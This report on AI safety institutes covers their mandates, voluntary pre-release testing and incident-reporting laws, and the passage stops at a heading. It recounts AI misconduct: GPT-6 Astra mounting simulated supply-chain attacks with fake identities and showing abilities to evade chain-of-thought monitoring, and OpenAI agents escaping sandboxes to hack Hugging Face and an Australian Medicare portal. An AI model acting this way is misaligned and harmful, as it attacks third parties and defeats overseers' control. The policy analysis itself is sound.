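# What AI safety institutes should do: testing, reporting, convening, dialogue and inspection

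## What AI safety institutes are and what a mandate contains

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan set up a third in February 2024, and other governments followed. None of the first three began with the power to force a company to hand over a model or to keep a model off the market. Governments and legislators disagree about whether an institute should have those powers, and whether it should also collect reports of accidents, bring companies together, host talks between states, or carry out inspections.

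The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI all work with the American institute, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Their models are general-purpose, so one model can write software, answer chemistry questions and, when its developer sets it up as an "agent", carry out a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. That breadth makes it hard to list in advance how people could misuse a new model, or what it might do that nobody asked for.

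*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), gives the main reasons governments wanted their own technical staff. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or where its abilities end, and connecting it to outside tools can give it new abilities. Developers ran safety tests but had no standard approach to quality, so officials had little basis for comparing companies' assurances. Some tests also bear on national security, and only government bodies authorised to handle sensitive information may run them.

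### Origins and names

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The government announced the institute on 2 November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would test new types of AI, conduct fundamental research and make its work available to the world.

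The United States announced its institute the same month and placed it in the Commerce Department. Japan put its own under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave" because they share a design and the process that led to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all of them. The European Commission's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, differs in that it enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it also has a safety unit that does much of what an institute does. Singapore repurposed an existing research centre, while Canada and France set up bodies about which little was known in 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network to share what their institutes learn.

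Two of the three founding institutes have since changed their names. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), the change put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of the institute's mission. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian reported plans for a new team to study AI-related crime. The abbreviation UK AISI fits both names.

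The American body has had three names. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The trade outlet FedScoop judged at the time that its primary role looked more or less the same. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI that September. This report uses CAISI for all periods.

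### What the first institutes did, and what has changed

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that the first wave of institutes had three functions in common. The first was research, mostly practical work on how to test models and make them safer. The second was standards, which in Japan and the United States meant helping to write procedures that companies could choose to follow. The third, which they called cooperation, was linking government with industry and society, and governments with one another. Evaluations of advanced models were central and drew on all three functions. They also found that no first-wave institute had regulatory powers. Their brief, which they call a simplified snapshot, describes what the institutes were doing in their first year, so it is not evidence that the work made AI safer.

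Two years on, the functions have changed more than the powers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still does research, and now also lists developing and testing mitigations, or ways to reduce the risks it finds. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* transferred responsibility for the institute to that department in July 2026, which moved it closer to the centre of government. In December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister had asked the institute to publish a letter in which it briefed him on growing risks. He also offered its expertise to other countries and to developers, for independent evaluation of their models. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

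CAISI has taken a different direction. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses it, lists its current tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess adversary countries' systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour, and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task fits poorly with the cooperation of 2024, when the institutes were trying to build a shared scientific view of the risks.

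Testing in the United States is also no longer the job of a single body. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. Assessments under the order "may build on" evaluations that CAISI already performs, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

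After all these changes in London and Washington, the institutes still have no compulsory powers. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the gaps it saw in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of a power to stop.

### The four parts of a mandate

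A mandate is what a government or legislature lays down for a public body. It has four parts: functions, the tasks the body carries out; powers, what it may compel others to do; duties, what it must do itself; and limits, what it may not do. Much of the disagreement about institutes is easier to follow when these parts are kept separate.

A government body that may only ask to test a new model has a function with no power behind it, because the developer can refuse. The US executive order of June 2026 works this way. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the government asks developers for access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. No company has to comply, but Mondaq adds that refusal could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation, so companies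 may still feel pressure to agree.

A body that *may require access* has a power. The EU AI Office can request information from developers and apply sanctions to enforce the AI Act. According to the OECD-hosted essay, it also has legal guarantees of access to models that other jurisdictions do not always have.

A mandate can include a duty to publish results, which is easy to overlook. UK AISI publishes selected portions of its results and withholds material that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, according to the British industry association techUK (2024). An institute without a duty to publish can stop publishing. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes no such duty, and the Associated Press found that the centre has stopped making its research public (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, carried by ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress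 began asking why in August. The same story contrasts this with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards.

Finally, a mandate can specify that the body *may not block release*. The June order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. In Britain, techUK said in 2024 that UK AISI is not a regulator and does not intend its tests to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe".

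These parts vary independently, and the combination matters more than any one of them. A body with guaranteed access but no duty to publish could learn of a serious hazard without telling the public, while one that must publish but has no right of access might have little to report. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a three-part test of accountability from the political theory of Mark Bovens: someone can observe what the governed party does, a competent body can make that party justify itself, and the body can impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong on this test for AI medical devices, because it reviews devices before sale and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. An institute that tests by agreement can supply some of the observation, but it would need a power that the first institutes did not receive to make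 a developer answer for the findings or to penalise it for ignoring them.

### Terms for the possible roles

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, measured the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent ones performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

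An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke its limits. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes one that came to light in September 2026, in which an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A *near miss* is an event in which a system nearly caused harm or broke its limits. The OpenAI case would have been a near miss if someone had stopped the model just before it hacked the website.

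*Reporting* means that a developer tells an authority about an incident, a risk or its own practices. Californian law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York law gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Convening* means that an authority or a trusted third party brings developers together to share information or agree on a practice. One large example is the consortium that NIST founded in 2024 alongside the American institute. It has more than 280 member organisations and, since May 2026, six task groups, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no records of the consortium's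 meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders can say little about what it has achieved.

*Dialogue* is a standing exchange between parties, often governments, that need not end in a decision. The network announced in Seoul is one.

*Inspection* means that an authority examines a developer's records, systems, staff or premises under a legal power that the developer may not refuse. An *audit* is a check of a developer against stated criteria by an outside organisation, usually a private one, under a contract or because a law requires it. People often use the two words interchangeably despite this difference. In September 2026 leading American developers agreed with the White House to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The agreement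 is voluntary and gives public officials no right to inspect the developers.

### Who holds which role today

Testing models before release is the most developed role of both the UK and US institutes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that UK AISI has had more access to unreleased models than any other independent body. The EU AI Office has the widest set of roles. Besides its powers over information and access, it works on codes of practice for developers. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to report serious incidents to it. The entries for Japan follow Araujo and colleagues' description of the position in 2024 and may be out of date.

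| Role | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | Japan's institute (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement; leads unclassified tests | Yes, with legal rights of access | Yes, without regulatory powers |
| Receiving incident reports | No mandatory scheme | Not among its listed tasks | Yes, under the AI Act | No power to require them |
| Convening developers | Yes, on research and proposed standards | Yes, on voluntary standards, with NIST | Yes, on codes of practice | Helps develop voluntary standards |
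| Dialogue with other governments | Yes | Yes, to represent US interests | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection | No | No | In part: information and model access | No |

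## Testing models by voluntary agreement

Institutes now spend much of their effort testing models that developers voluntarily let them examine. The two sides usually sign a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding written statement of what each intends to do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the American institute, now CAISI, in August 2024, offering access to new models before and after public release (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two older ones (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In Britain, UK AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

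### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

One example is UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The fullest account of the tests is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks.

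**Agreement and access.** OpenAI had no legal duty to share Astra with the British government. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested the model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. His staff could read Astra's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They had limited time and did not complete their tests of how well outsiders could monitor Astra during long tasks.

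UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment and checked whether it stayed within the exercise. Other language models generated the response to every action, so nothing Astra did reached a real system. In some runs Astra went outside the exercise and began a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people build into their own products. It first made legitimate contributions to an open-source project to build trust. It also wrote malicious code for the project and created fake identities to deceive its developers.

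Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left open whether it could use the internet. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did it in 2 of 500. Clearer instructions removed most of the problem in the simulation, but few customers will think of every boundary they need to state.

It is unclear how far the 12% figure applies to real systems. In its chain of thought, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. The institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

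More realistic tests have their own dangers. UK AISI runs some cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one such test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

A second group of tests concerned monitoring. Developers try to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, which works less well if the model can do without one or control what it writes there. UK AISI measured the difficulty, expressed as a length of time, of the competition maths problems that Astra could solve half the time with no written working. Astra's result was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. UK AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities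 that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so. It warned that the maths figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

UK AISI privately shares the problems it finds with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), said of developers in a New York Times feature that The Indian Express carried earlier in 2026, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." His team had just broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

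The fix is the hardest step for outsiders to see. OpenAI has described an earlier case in which CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, and later attacked the released version to look for vulnerabilities. For Astra, OpenAI reports UK AISI's findings but does not link them to a particular change. OpenAI says its own internal use of Astra shaped the safeguards at launch, including a system that watches for misbehaviour and can pause a conversation. UK AISI's results may also have contributed, but the published findings do not show whether they did.

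**Publication.** OpenAI printed a summary of the results in the system card on the day of release. UK AISI published its own post 25 days later, on 28 September, and reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than previous OpenAI models. The card's headline claim was that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both statements can be true, because the two organisations ran different tests. But someone who read only OpenAI's headline claims would have been more reassured, which is a good reason to have an outside tester that publishes under its own name.

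### The case for having no powers

Those who favour an institute without powers argue first that developers will trust it more. A developer that expects a fine has reason to hand over as little as possible, but it can be frank about weaknesses with a body that cannot punish it. De Zoete made a version of this argument to the committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

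UK AISI has had unusual access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in global networks. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and that the institute released findings six days after the announcement. Frontier developers have also let the institute's staff attack the internal systems that monitor their models.

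It is less clear that companies trust UK AISI because it lacks regulatory powers. The institute also has about 100 employees, £360 million of government money and close ties to the intelligence agencies, which companies might also value in a regulator. Even with that trust, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their leading models.

Relying on voluntary agreements may also help an institute recruit. People who know how frontier models work mostly learned it in the companies, and they may be more willing to join a technical body than to police their former colleagues. UK AISI has recruited well while paying staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Some of them call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that public service attracts them at least as much as the institute's lack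 of powers. Recruits from industry can also bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined.

The best-supported argument for voluntary testing is that it can start quickly. UK AISI reported on 5 February 2024, three months after its launch, that it had begun testing models before their release. A law would have taken much longer. In the United States, a bill to make such reviews compulsory reached Congress only on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk, and went to two House committees.

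*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. Hatheway adds that CAISI is not independent of the companies, since it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She gives no example of a finding that CAISI softened, and UK AISI's post on Astra shows that an institute can publish an unwelcome result about a company it depends on. Her objection about consequences is harder to answer, because the developer alone decides what to do about a weakness that testing finds.

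### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), made voluntary testing in the United States more formal. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks of hacking abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A voluntary framework lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

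The access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the model is released to those partners, so the public may get it much later, or never. The order sets no minimum. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

Section 3(c) of the order withholds authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it applies only to section 3. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the order does not rule out the government holding a model back.

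Within weeks, the government used other means. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a Commerce Department directive, and that the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI agreed to a limited rollout, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wrote to employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". Two people later told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Much of this rests on unnamed sources, but it fits the informal pressure that Mondaq had warned of.

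### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The same pressure soon reached UK AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official, according to enikos.gr's Greek-language article *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

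A British official, again unnamed, then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies.

The only refusal on the record came earlier, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. De Zoete acknowledged this in his letter and wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, so it is reasonable to infer, though not confirmed, that it was acting on a government request at that point. Nobody has similarly confirmed that OpenAI withheld anything. UK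 AISI had tested Astra before its release, which is compatible with the official's account if American agencies had reviewed it first.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called the earlier position a "ban", which overstates the reported request. The next day, Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

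By saying "retain", Narayan avoided admitting any loss of access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan named only one of the models under test. It came from Google, which the reported request did not target, so his statement does not establish that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the figure of 17 days. This matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it is best read as the time between two news stories. For Mythos 5.1, the gap had already lasted 40 days by 11 October.

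The episode weakens the argument from trust because the companies' own government, which had no part in the agreements, could still interrupt them. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic had tired of working with UK AISI or feared what it would find. Britain regained access fairly quickly through diplomacy, without a statute. But Narayan would not promise that it would last, and told reporters that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly argue that UK AISI, which they regard as highly effective, can no longer take privileged access for granted.

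### What a test by agreement cannot show

A voluntary test covers only the models that a developer chooses to provide. De Zoete claimed access to "a range of models", but that range can exclude one of the most capable, as it did with Mythos 5.1. The American process has a different gap, because officials planned in August to apply it only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Institutes can download open-weight models and test them without permission, as UK AISI and CAISI jointly did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. But once an institute can download a model, so can everyone else, and the developer can no longer fix problems before release.

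Tests before public release also provide little information about what happens inside the company until then. OpenAI's staff used Astra as a coding agent before the public could, after an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI considered the model dangerous enough to need safeguards even for internal work. It had already introduced strict controls on training and evaluation after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when its agents escaped the bounds of OpenAI's own testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute that examines a nearly finished model cannot catch a failure of that kind, which may happen months earlier and depends on how the developer secures its own systems. UK AISI's work on companies' internal monitors addresses part of this problem, and assessors placed inside a company could observe more of what happens there.

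It is even harder to establish how a finding affects the decision to release a model. The UK government claims that UK AISI's evaluations help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but that number does not show how many the developers fixed, or whether any release waited for a fix. With Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both drew on an internal report, of which OpenAI has published only a summary. UK AISI recorded 60 attacks in 499 runs and OpenAI released the model, but outsiders cannot tell whether those attacks delayed the release, changed its terms or made no difference.

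## Incident reporting to a public authority

Incident reporting can cover periods that pre-release testing misses, including the months a model spends inside the company. The authority can use the reports to make repeat incidents less likely.

Any reporting scheme has to settle five questions: which developers must report, what they must report, to whom, how fast, and who sees the report afterwards. A weak rule on one question can make a strict rule on another ineffective. For instance, a 24-hour deadline does not apply to an event outside the scheme's definition of an incident.

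### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act imposes the duty to report, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets the deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

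The California entries below come from the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For New York, the information on who must report comes from the law firm Davis Polk. The New York deadlines and incident types come from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which is a weaker source than the Act itself.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
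|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Access to, tampering with or theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same four types, in similar terms | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
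| By whom? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | All frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| To whom? | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
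| How fast? | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who sees it? | State officials, who may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies; exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The office, which publishes annual reports from 2028 | The AI Office and national authorities, under confidentiality rules |

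The American thresholds are high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both laws do not cover most near misses, because only the deception category can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing of great value has been destroyed.

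California's officials have already applied the definition to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. In August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is defensible, but under the office's reading the state had no right to a report on an event in which hundreds of agents had broken into another company.

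SB 53 has a second reporting channel that depends less on harm having occurred. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers write both the assessment and the summary, so the office learns about the risks they have identified.

### How a report could prevent the next incident

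Incident reporting prevents further failures only if someone notices the incident and reports it, an analyst works out the cause, others who could suffer the same failure hear about it, and they change something. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about one incident in three would lead to a change.

Incidents are hard for a developer to notice when it runs huge numbers of agents. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But a victim usually cannot tell whose model was responsible.

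A developer that notices an incident must decide whether it has to report it, and to whom. The definitions leave room for judgement. Under SB 53, for example, a lawyer has to decide whether a model's deception "materially" increased a catastrophic risk. A company that would rather not report can usually find a reading that doesn't require it to.

Finding the cause takes much more than the report. A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The office must review what it receives, but the law's reporting provisions give it no power to demand logs or interview engineers. Even investigators with far more material can miss the cause if the company sets the terms of the investigation. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging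 Face attack, but they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had seen irregularities as early as May.

The analyst's finding then has to reach other developers while it is still useful. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software packages. Another developer with a similar service would want to know within days. California's yearly summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and will leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. It could show a trend, but engineers are unlikely to learn from it what to repair.

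A company may not fix a problem even when it knows exactly what went wrong. California's attorney general alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the attorney general also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, OpenAI had not yet made its systems stop a run automatically, even though it had learned more than any other company from the July attack.

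### The Medicare portal

The intrusion into an Australian government health website shows several of these failures. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an internal agent to research medical spending, without the safeguards it gives its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

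Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got the server to run instructions it sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

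| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
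| 19 September | Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review earlier runs, of which there were billions. It then took about four weeks to tell Australia. Throughout that time, OpenAI knew of a vulnerability in a government server that the server's owner was unaware of, so anyone else who found it could have used it too.

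OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately and is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

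Australia's government lost time as well. OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Australian systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Requiring developers to report incidents would have helped less if nobody in government was ready to receive the report.

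Of the laws in the first table, SB 53 almost certainly would not have required OpenAI to report sooner. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the public accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls. If the breach had qualified, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the report would have gone to California, and the statute's list of bodies that may receive a copy includes no foreign government, so Australia would have depended on the US federal government to pass the news on.

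New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August, but the RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its incident types are close to California's. The European rules come closest to requiring a report. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI would have had to send the EU AI Office an initial report within five days, by about 17 August. That is doubtful, because the agent read non-public files on a statistics site outside the EU. It is also unclear how far the duty covers unreleased models. This report, too, would not have gone to the victim.

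None of this would have shortened the first eight weeks, because the Californian and European deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. A duty to look for incidents would address that delay. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed SB 53 before the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). For the four weeks after 12 August, a rule requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agent broke into would have been more useful. SB 53's reporting provisions don't include one.

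### Evidence from older fields

AI incident reporting is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on later incidents. Older fields offer some evidence, but most of it concerns individual steps between reporting an incident and preventing later ones.

The clearest result is that publicising one employer's safety violations improves compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Employers fined just above the cutoff are likely to resemble those fined just below it. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this similarity to separate the effect of the press release from that of the inspection and the fine. Where OSHA had issued a press release, later inspections of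 other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the fined employer found 73% fewer violations. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

This is good evidence that firms change their behaviour when a regulator publicly names a peer, but weaker evidence for a scheme like California's. OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, so employers could not avoid exposure by failing to report, and the press releases named them. SB 53 relies on developers to report their own incidents and then withholds their names, which removes the pressure that Johnson measured. Publishing the names would restore some of that pressure, but it would also give developers more reason to decide that an incident does not qualify.

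American states passed laws at different times requiring organisations to tell customers when someone had stolen their data. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used the staggered dates to compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each state's law. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and the commission's figures miss many thefts. Still, the laws gave the people at risk a chance to protect themselves, which nobody gave Services Australia until September.

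### How NASA protects those who report

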